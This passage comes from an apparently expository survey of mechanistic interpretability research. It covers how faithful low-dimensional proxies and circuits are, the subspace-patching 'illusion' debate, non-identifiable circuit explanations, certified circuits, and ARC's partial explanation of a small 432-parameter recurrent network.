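|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement with four dimensions | Faithful |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing brackets | Nearly perfect | Deviates considerably | Faithful |
| Greater depth | Nesting deeper than ten | About 75% | Fails at some depths that the network handles | Slightly more accurate than the network |

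Clustering produced the same kind of gap as SVD. The result for unseen structures is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation, because the network had almost no trouble with them, whereas predictions based on the four-dimensional proxy would have included failures.

On short sequences with unseen structures, the simplified head tended to attend to a bracket that came too early, usually by an even number of positions. That fits a proxy that keeps the odd-or-even signal but blurs the exact depth. At depths 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional proxy often failed where the network succeeded. The proxy's attention errors resembled the network's only at familiar depths, so it could account for some of the network's mistakes there but not for the new ones beyond depth ten.

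One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. At greater depths, the network may still give the correct bracket the most attention but give other brackets more than it does at shallower depths, and the mixture can produce the wrong answer. One-hot attention keeps only the top choice, so it gets some of these cases right. Describing the head as attending to the matching bracket would therefore overstate how well the network performs, even where that bracket does get the most attention.

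### How much of the gap comes from new kinds of input

Friedman and colleagues treat seen structures as in-distribution and unseen structures as a test of generalisation, but one of their controls complicates this division. They drew fresh sequences from the same source as the training data, and nearly all of them had unseen structures because so many structures are possible. Results on these sequences were nearly identical to those on long sequences with unseen structures.

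So the proxies diverged from the network on new samples from the training source, which is an in-distribution failure by the usual definition. The set with seen structures, where no sequence was longer than 30 tokens, was an unusually easy test. Length explains only part of the drop in agreement, since the proxies also agreed less with the network on short sequences with unseen structures. Of the three tests in the table, only the one with greater depth clearly takes the network beyond its training source. A proxy can match the network almost perfectly on an easy held-out set and still fail on other data from the same source.

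For greater depth, Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may separate the deeper levels partly along directions that the sample barely uses. In their plots, the vectors for new depths fell roughly where expected but closer together. SVD fitted to shallow sequences would drop any extra directions that keep these depths apart. They note that they could not predict where new depths would fall without working out how the earlier layers produce these vectors. A simple check would be to fit the same number of directions to deep sequences and see whether agreement recovers.

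They also cite research showing that networks represent a feature more weakly when it is rare in training or hard to compute. Such features add little variance, so PCA tends to drop them, yet difficult inputs may depend on them. This explains why the SVD and clustering proxies underestimate the network, while one-hot attention, which uses no data, does not. Under classical theory, simpler models should generalise better, but here that held only for the simplification that happened to suit the task.

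### Code and simple commands

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the gap appears in less artificial data by training four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then built proxies by projecting the keys and queries of one head at a time onto fewer dimensions. The proxies agreed with the original models more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested, though each comparison used only three training runs.

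On Java functions with deeper nesting, there was a gap for closing brackets but no discernible gap over all characters. In human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so a model can predict it without matching brackets precisely. Consistent with this, the gap for closing brackets grew somewhat when Friedman and colleagues randomised the bracket types and added more of them.

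The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. The most extreme case was a head that appears to be an induction head, where reducing 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Averaging over all 16 heads and all characters would have hidden this gap almost completely.

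Those percentages cover only characters the model predicted correctly. For closing brackets the model got wrong, agreement was lower overall, as with most circuits in the last section. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code was generally smaller.

The gap does not appear in every test. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to translate commands such as "turn thrice" into a list of actions. When the test combined the verb "jump" with other words for the first time, the model was about 99% accurate and its proxies showed no discernible gap. Earlier research had found that models that generalise well on this test place "jump" close to the other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs should also suit "jump". When the test required longer outputs than any in training, the model was about 60% accurate and its proxies showed a small but consistent gap.

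All of these models are small, and each proxy simplifies one head or layer at a time. In practice, explanations often simplify a whole circuit, so errors from one simplified component feed into the next. Friedman and colleagues expect that this might widen the gap, but they did not test it.

### When a single direction seems to carry the information

Projection tests whether a few directions are enough. A related experiment tests what one direction carries, by leaving the rest of the activation alone and changing it only along that direction. If **x** is the activation on the current input, **x**′ the activation on another input, and **v** a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

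**x** + (**v**·**x**′ − **v**·**x**) **v**.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can then change as it should even when the network does not store the information along **v**.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it never changes on real inputs.

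The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one. Patching along it, with an input of 5 as the source and an input of 1 as the target, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to transfer the input perfectly, even though it leaves the unit that carries the input unchanged. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch converts that difference into activity in the dormant unit. Patching along either unit alone would have left the output at 1.

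The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the position signal in the IOI task, which determines whether the name mover heads avoid the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They ran one search in the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal should be, and another in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task. This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

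| What they patched | Margin removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

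A figure above 100% means that the network favours the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the MLP direction loses most of it. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the network's preference for the correct name. "Disconnected" has a narrower meaning for the residual stream, where every direction is read by at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues used the directions that the three name mover heads do not read.

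They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect, so finding one can't reveal what the MLP learned. They argue that such directions probably exist in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

A second case involved factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch is closely related to a method for editing facts in a model's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that the editing method works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

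### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so even a good direction usually has a disconnected part, and a test that removes this part can reject good explanations.

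They illustrate this with the copying network. Makelov and colleagues regard the direction (0, 0, 1), the third unit, as correct. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the direction fails the test.

But the 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Patching with the remainder rescaled to that length changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the full effect remains. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse, but it removes the loss.

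This doesn't make the test work in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rescaling leaves the same remainder, and so gives the same output of 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and the test can't distinguish the two candidates. Both teams also note that the example is ambiguous. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction the ordinary one, and Wu and colleagues see the network as copying its input in two different ways.

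The argument about GPT-2 needs evidence from GPT-2 itself. In that model, the MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction does not. The search also finds a working direction when the weights are random. The reply is right that a disconnected part alone is no reason to reject a direction, but it does not explain why the search should succeed on random weights.

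Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. The patch switched only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove a large percentage of the margin without doing anything of interest. If it lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the margin but leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half the margin matters even if it cannot switch the answer alone. The average margin on IOI is about 3.5, much larger than in the example above, and removing nearly half of it is a real effect. The remaining question is whether that effect is related to how the network normally works.

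The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may have found a direction that only produces the second answer, and Wu and colleagues expect that it would not work on other facts. This objection does not apply to the IOI result, where the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

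The two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they switched about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. They also agree that directions of this kind will be common. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in places like the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and combining it with evidence beyond the change in output.

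A direction is "dormant" only relative to a set of inputs. Activations that never vary along a direction on IOI sentences might vary along it on other text, and the direction would then affect the output without patching. PCA fitted to IOI sentences would drop such a direction, while DAS might use it. With either method, the researcher should check whether activations vary along the direction on natural inputs of the kind the explanation is supposed to cover.

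### Compressing the weights instead

One can also look for a few important directions in a network's weights. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, tried this on small transformers that learned three kinds of arithmetic at once: *x* + *y*, *xy* and *x*² + *y*², each reduced to its remainder after division by 97. These networks first memorise their training examples and much later begin to solve new ones. Xu trained 15 of them, in three sizes and with five strengths of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

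Xu compressed the change in the weights between the start and end of training, leaving the input and output layers intact. One method applied SVD to each weight matrix separately. Another stacked all the matrices and applied SVD to the stack. The third applied PCA to snapshots of all the weights taken during training.

| Network | Range of accuracy over the 15 networks |
|---|---|
| Intact | 97.9–99.7% |
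| 64 components kept in each matrix | 3.3–86.9% |
| Half the components of the stack kept | 0.9–10.6% |
| 5 components of the training path kept | 93.5–99.4% |

Xu reports that accuracy stayed near the 1% expected from guessing with 50 components per matrix, although these kept about 88% of the squared size of the weight changes. With 64 components per matrix, accuracy was 67–87% under the weakest weight decay and only 3–8% under the strongest, even though the singular values were spread out in much the same way. Two networks can therefore keep almost the same share of variance at each number of components and still differ greatly in accuracy after compression.

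Xu concludes that the learned algorithm is "globally low-rank" but "locally full-rank", meaning that a few directions describe the whole learning path while each matrix needs most of its components. The evidence is stronger for the second claim than for the first. The total change in the weights is a single vector, so one direction, from the initial weights to the final ones, would reconstruct the network exactly. It is therefore not very surprising that five directions taken from the path come close. Each direction has an entry for every weight, so storing five takes more numbers than storing the compressed weights. The method also needs snapshots from training, which researchers often don't have for a published model.

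Xu compressed weights rather than activations, and measured accuracy rather than agreement with the intact network, so the experiment does not test the proxies that Friedman and colleagues used. A head's activations can lie in a few dimensions on real inputs even if its weight matrices need many, because real inputs may use only a small part of what the matrices can do. For the same reason, a low-dimensional plot of the activations gives little information about inputs that use another part. Xu's networks are small and the task is unusually exact, so the failure may be less severe in language models.

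### What to report

Researchers who explain a model using a few dimensions should report which inputs they used to find the directions and how much variance those directions keep on every test set, without refitting them.

The report should also give agreement with the network separately for each test set, and within each set for inputs that the network gets right and wrong. If the proxy simplifies several heads, the report should include the worst head as well as the average, as the induction head in the Java models shows. Accuracy is a useful extra column because it shows whether the proxy underestimates the network or, like one-hot attention, overestimates it.

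A single value of *k* can make a proxy look better or worse than it is, so the report should show agreement as *k* rises. With PCA or SVD, agreement must reach 100% when *k* equals the full number of dimensions, so the important result is how large *k* has to be to get there. If familiar inputs need four dimensions and new inputs need 20, the explanation leaves out up to 16 dimensions that the network uses. The researcher should choose *k* on familiar inputs before looking at the new ones, since a large enough *k* will always hide the gap.

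When a gap appears, fitting new directions to the unfamiliar inputs helps explain it. In the worked example, keeping only the second coordinate gives the new keys scores of 3 and −1, so the proxy chooses A again. One dimension is still enough there, but it is a different one. If the same *k* fails even after refitting, the network probably needs more dimensions on those inputs, and it may take many more directions from the familiar sample to cover them. The refitted proxy then needs its own test on inputs not used to fit it.

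## When several circuits pass the same tests

The tests described so far are applied to one explanation at a time, so other explanations might also pass them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is non-identifiable if another explanation that makes different claims about the mechanism fits the same evidence equally well. Two such explanations can make the same predictions for every input tested so far but different predictions for a new one.

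### Two algorithms for one circuit

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute it:

*h*₁ = *a* + *b*, *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 0.5), *y* = 3*h*₁ − 4*h*₂.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe this circuit as a series of yes-or-no steps, a researcher has to decide when each unit counts as "on". At least two choices work:

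- Account A: *h*₁ is on from 1 upwards and detects that at least one input is 1. *h*₂ is on at 1.5 and detects that both are. The output is 1 when *h*₁ is on and *h*₂ is off.
- Account B: *h*₁ is on only at 2 and detects that both inputs are 1. *h*₂ is on from 0.5 upwards and detects that at least one is. The output is 1 when *h*₂ is on and *h*₁ is off.

The accounts give the two units opposite roles, and both are right on all four inputs. We can distinguish them by swapping activations. If we run the network on (0, 1) but give *h*₂ the value it has on (1, 1), the output is 3 × 1 − 4 × 1.5 = −3, which is a 0 if we count only outputs above 0.5 as 1. Account A predicts this 0, but account B predicts 1. Six combinations of the units' values never occur on real inputs, and account A is right about all of them, while account B is right about none.

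### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues looked for rivals like these in MLPs trained on Boolean functions such as XOR. These networks are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies. "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets it. "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network's activations for a place that might implement it. Many explanations remained under both strategies.

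| What they counted | What it had to satisfy | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Reproduce the network's behaviour | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Map activations consistently to the steps of an algorithm | 45,543 |
| Mappings from an algorithm to the network | Match the network causally, under interventions | 159 |

That is about 536 interpretations per circuit. Some may differ only in wording, since calling a unit "on" when its value is low instead of high changes only the description. Some circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed the kind of intervention test that separated the two accounts above. Such tests don't guarantee that only one account will pass.

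It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Ordinary text constrains an explanation much more than a task with four possible inputs does, but a large network also has vastly more subsets of components to choose from, too many to list. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for one copying task, so searches do return different circuits in practice, although those circuits seemed to share a mechanism.

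### Trying to separate two XOR circuits

A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, continued in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, investigates which of several equally good circuits is the right one. These are toy results from a few tiny networks.

The main network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. It outputs one logit, and a positive value counts as a 1. The experimenters trained it on XOR with noise added to the inputs (standard deviation 0.2), then listed its subcircuits by which units they keep. Several gave the right answer on all four input pairs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Choosing the one with the fewest connections didn't identify a single subcircuit, because some had the same number of connections in different places.

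Two subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, performed best. Adding noise to the inputs made every subcircuit sometimes disagree with the network, but it barely distinguished these two. Subcircuit 34 gave the same answer as the network more often, while the logits of subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely around (0, 0). Scaling the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), didn't distinguish them either.

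The experimenters then trained the network again with almost no noise (standard deviation 0.001). The retrained network also got the four inputs right, but its answers between and beyond them differed greatly from the first network's. The ranking of the top subcircuits now depended on the test. Subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise than subcircuit 47, but 47 did better on scaled inputs. Some subcircuits were more accurate than the network under noise, which by definition makes them less faithful to it. Training on four exact points leaves the network's behaviour everywhere else undetermined, so it is not surprising that its subcircuits differ from one another there.

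Back on the first network, they changed the activation of one unit at a time and checked whether the subcircuit still predicted the network's output:

| Unit changed | Value within its normal range | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Little effect, and both pass | All subcircuits fail |

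Number 34 performs best on average across the four conditions. The experimenters were rightly not fully convinced, because its advantage comes mainly from a small difference in one condition.

They take the failures in the last cell as a sign that the boundary of a circuit leaks. The failures do show that the excluded units can still affect the output. But a subcircuit cannot respond to a change in a unit it doesn't contain, so it will inevitably disagree with the full network in some cases if that unit affects the output at all. The hidden units use the tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. If the intervention set units to values outside that range, no input could produce those values, and the failures would be an artefact of the intervention, as with some ablations. A better test would look for unusual inputs that drive the excluded units to the most extreme values they can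 reach, and check whether the subcircuit fails on those inputs.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

A related problem arises between networks. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to report whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate. To find the units that carry the running answer, the researchers let a network read the start of one sequence, replaced some of its six hidden units' activations with those from the start of a second sequence, and let it continue. A set of units passes if, in more than 90% of cases, the network answers as though it had read the start of the second sequence.

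The smallest set that passed had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in one. The tests covered every set of units on all 512 combinations of sequences, so the differences are not due to sampling error. Someone who worked out the circuit in one of these networks would often be wrong to assume that a retrained copy had the same circuit.

They also applied the test to IOI in GPT-2 small and in five other models with the same architecture, which were trained identically except for the random seed. They swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last token between two prompts that differed only in which name repeats, and therefore in the correct answer. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. At 95%, the other five needed either two or three. In one of those five,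 the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

Finding three heads is consistent with the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, because the two results support different claims. The swapped outputs already contain whatever earlier heads computed about the other prompt, so the test finds heads that are enough to deliver the answer and leaves out many of the heads that compute it.

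This experiment also gives some support for identifiability, because it shows that a demanding criterion can leave only one candidate. In each of the six models, only one set of the minimum size drawn from the 14 most influential heads passed, and in the five seed models it was the only pair that passed among all 10,296 pairs of heads. But the question is narrow, and moving the threshold from 90% to 95% can change the answer.

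### What a finite experiment can settle

He and colleagues also ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They built a recurrent network and a simple chain of units whose outputs, at a fixed delay, depend on the input in exactly the same way. No number of trials that record only the input and that output can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

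When a claim can be settled, the cost depends on how close it is to being false. Suppose a set of heads passes the swap test with probability μ, and the claim is that μ exceeds a threshold τ. The information gained per trial is at most

*D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)],

which is the KL divergence between the true success rate and the threshold. To establish the claim with at most a 5% chance of error, an experiment needs at least ln(20)/*D* trials on average. With a threshold of 90%, that gives:

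| True success rate | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 94% | 293 |
| 92% | about 1,260 |
| 91% | about 5,230 |

Halving the distance between a circuit's score and the threshold roughly quadruples the amount of testing needed. The tests that He and colleagues ran on circuits needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum. A common shortcut is to score many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report whichever clears the threshold. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this shortcut accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

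One example is enough to show that some small set of heads is sufficient. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes much more compute, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Excluding just the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

In seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the team wrote down 223 claims about circuits in advance and established 220 of them. One result repeats the pattern from the small networks. Three Qwen2.5 models recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads to carry the answer, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each need exactly three.

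These guarantees are stronger than a score alone, but they apply only to prompts from the source the experimenters used, which for the GPT-2 models was a set of 12 templates. They also concern which heads carry an answer, not what those heads compute, so two different algorithms for the same heads could both be consistent with the guarantees.

### A wrong cause that passes

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that a false account of a mechanism can pass even a causal test. It challenges causal abstraction, the formal theory behind many such tests. A causal abstraction is a simpler model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. It is valid if every intervention on an intermediate variable of the simpler model has a counterpart in the network that produces the corresponding result.

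Suppose a system has two inputs that are always equal, but only one of them (the live input) affects the output. The post shows that a simple model in which the other (the idle input) produces the output meets the definition over the inputs that actually occur. But the model is wrong about the cause, and its prediction would be wrong as soon as the two inputs differed.

The post argues that a good abstraction must capture how a network gets its answers, because learning this is the point of looking inside. The two models' equivalence on these inputs is therefore not enough to make the simple one a good abstraction. A researcher who finds that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output on numbers nobody has tried. An abstraction that only matches the network on the tried inputs doesn't justify such predictions.

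The first reply in the thread objects that the problem is not specific to causal abstraction. Given any network, any abstraction of it and any finite list of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on the list but differently on one further input. The abstraction fits both networks on the list, so every causal model needs some assumption about its inputs. The post's author agrees, and says that researchers should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But the author's complaint is that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism, which is a different problem from failing to guarantee generalisation.

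A second reply is that explanations with a narrow range should be allowed if they state that range, because networks do learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs. Here, the explanation would state that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The author accepts that this restriction would make the predictions correct but denies that it would make the explanation good, even on those inputs.

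The author is right about this example, though stating the range works better in other cases. With the max network, the account "it outputs *b* whenever *b* is at least as large as *a*" is correct about both the output and its cause. In the puzzle, adding "when the inputs are equal" doesn't correct the claim that the idle input causes the output. Saying that an input causes the output implies that changing this input alone would change the output, which is a claim about inputs outside the stated range. The researcher therefore has to test such an input, even if it never occurs in practice, or make a weaker true claim, such as "the output equals the value that the two inputs share."

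### Keeping only the stable components

One response to all this is to keep the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the particular examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* does so with any existing search method:

1. Take the examples that define the behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles, and delete each one with a fixed probability, by default 60% for images.
2. Run the search on what is left. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
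3. Keep a component if more than 95% of the runs select it, and certify it as excluded if more than 95% leave it out.
4. Abstain on every other component, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of the runs that photograph was deleted anyway, so those runs are unaffected. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. For *r* edits, deletion probability *p* and required share τ, the same reasoning gives

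τ − (1 − *p*^*r*) ≥ 0.5, or *r* ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln *p*.

This comes to 1.17 with the default settings for images, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger datasets allow a higher deletion probability, which extends the guarantee to up to 59 edits.

The theorem as printed also includes the stronger claim that the component would be certified again on the edited dataset. That does not follow, because the calculation guarantees only that most runs will still make the same choice, and 55% is well short of 95%. For example, suppose a search always selects a component unless one particular photograph is present. Adding that photograph lowers the share of runs that select it from 100% to 60%, so the component loses its certificate after a single edit.

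The case for the method also rests on its results. If a component's selection depends on a few examples, it may well reflect an accident of the sample, such as the wrists that appear in photographs of digital watches. In that class, the components that the method kept responded to watch faces and dials, and many that it dropped responded to hands and wrists. The circuits also did better on unfamiliar images. These are the results for ResNet-101, an image classifier, with circuits found on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

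| Test images | Network's accuracy | Uncertified circuits | Certified circuits | Most the certified circuits can agree with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 83% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 83% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 65% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 13% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. On ImageNet-A, the network is right on 7% of images and the certified circuits on 94%. They can both be right on at most 7% and both wrong on at most 6%, so they give the same answer at most 13% of the time. The circuits are therefore nearly always wrong as an explanation of what the network does with these photographs. They may still show that the network contains the features it would need to do better.

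Even the accuracy is easy to misread, because the evaluation runs each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the parts that support other answers could likewise raise the score by biasing the circuit toward its own class.

In GPT-2 small, where the network itself does well, certification mostly made circuits smaller. The certified circuit for the greater-than task had 80% fewer connections than the uncertified one and was equally accurate on shifted prompts. On shifted prompts for a harder version of IOI, the network was 79% accurate, the uncertified circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%.

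Stability does not make an explanation unique, either. A search that always broke ties alphabetically could return the same one of Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits every time and have it certified as stable, even though the other 84 fit equally well. The certificate covers only edits to the examples, so it does not show that a different search method would find the same circuit, that the circuit agrees with the network, or that the description of what its components do is correct.

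### Simplicity and other tie-breakers

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and philosophers of science have studied how they do it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this work to neural networks. They begin with a real case in which two teams published incompatible mechanisms for the same model, each of which looked valid. Their proposal is to prefer explanations with "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Four of these bear most directly on rival circuits:

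- Simplicity: the explanation posits few parts or takes few words to state.
- Unification: it connects observations that would otherwise need separate explanations.
- Being hard to vary: no small change improves the balance between how well it fits the data and how complex it is.
- Fruitfulness: it succeeds on data that were not available when someone devised it.

Unification is the most useful virtue for choosing between circuits that pass the same tests. Suppose two circuits explain IOI equally well, but the heads in one also explain how the network copies repeated phrases. Unification is a reason to prefer that circuit, since it requires fewer coincidences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research neglects unification, because researchers mostly study one task at a time. Researchers still need to check that a reused head does the same job in each task, since the induction heads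 in the IOI circuit don't play their usual role.

Requiring explanations to be hard to vary counts against rescuing them with exceptions. For example, adding a special rule to the IOI algorithm just for DoubleIO prompts would make the account longer, and the extra length would be justified only if the rule helped the account fit more of the data.

Simplicity is the most familiar tie-breaker but the least dependable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three ways to measure it (the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and acknowledge that the field has not agreed on one. Different measures can favour different explanations. Some rival explanations are also equally simple. The XOR circuits had equal numbers of connections, and accounts A and B above tie on all three measures.

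An account that clearly beats its rivals can still be wrong. On pairs where *b* is at least as large as *a*, "it outputs *b*" and "it outputs the larger number" both fit perfectly, and the first is simpler. People usually prefer simple theories because complicated ones can fit noise in the data. But a trained network may really be complicated, and then this preference favours accounts that leave something out.

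Fruitfulness is therefore the best of the four virtues for choosing between circuits, though using it requires another test. When no further test is possible, the other three give a reason to bet on one explanation, and researchers should report that choice as a bet.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a single right explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be necessary for understanding a network but not for predicting or controlling it. If all the surviving explanations predict the same output on every input that matters, the prediction doesn't depend on which of them is true. Physicists use several formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions and don't consider this a problem.

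Several circuits may also pass the same tests because the network contains several. GPT-2 small's backup heads take over when the usual name movers are ablated, so more than one set of heads can copy the name. An account that listed only one set would be less accurate than one that listed both.

However, controlling a network demands more of an account than predicting its outputs. Accounts A and B make the same predictions on all four inputs to the small XOR network, but only A is useful for editing it. Suppose an engineer wants the network to return 1 when both inputs are 1 as well. According to account A, *h*₂ detects that case, so the engineer sets *h*₂ to zero. The output becomes 3*h*₁, which is 0, 3 or 6, and the edit works. According to account B, *h*₁ is the detector. Setting *h*₁ to zero instead leaves −4*h*₂, which is never positive, so the network returns 0 for every input.

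It makes sense to keep all the competing circuits and look for inputs or interventions on which their predictions differ. If two circuits are written out as algorithms, this search doesn't require running the network. Running it once on a case where they differ then rules out at least one of them, provided their predictions are definite. If a thorough search finds no difference within the range that matters, there is no immediate need to choose between them. Their agreement is still weak evidence about inputs beyond that range, because they all passed the tests by fitting the same data and may all omit the same component.

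## A worked case: a 432-parameter network explained in part

It is hard to tell how much a circuit account of a language model leaves out, because nobody has a complete account to compare it with. Such a comparison is closer to possible for very small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to combine interpretability with formal verification, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has only a partial explanation of the next largest it has studied in depth, which has 432.

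### The network

The network reads ten numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve centred on zero), and has to give the position of the second largest. It is a recurrent network with 16 hidden units, or neurons. Its hidden state **h** is a list of their 16 values, which it updates each time it reads a number *x*:

**h**₀ = 0

**h**ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh **h**ₜ + W_hi *x*ₜ), for *t* = 0 to 9

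logits = W_oh **h**₁₀

W_hh holds the 256 weights between neurons, W_hi the 16 weights from the input, and W_oh the 160 weights from the neurons to the ten logits, for a total of 432. The network has no biases, the constants that many networks add at each step. Its answer is the position with the highest logit, which is correct for 95.3% of sequences.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for its accuracy deduced from its weights and structure rather than from running samples. Some mechanistic estimates are very crude. This network chooses among ten positions, so one could put its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates by two standards.

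One compares error with compute. Random sampling is the rival, and its error is easy to work out. If the true accuracy is *p*, measuring it on *N* random sequences gives an average squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*.

With *p* = 0.953 and *N* = 10,000, the typical sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. Each run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, and a mechanistic estimate that uses the same number has to be at least as accurate. A single close estimate could be luck, so ARC wants the average error over many networks. These can be copies trained from different random seeds or copies of one network with noise added to its weights, which takes less compute. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if given suitable advice about the network.

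Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that requires three rare, independent conditions. Estimating how often all three hold by directly sampling the output would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about three million.

The other standard is surprise accounting, which ARC set out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*. It measures an explanation in bits:

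total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

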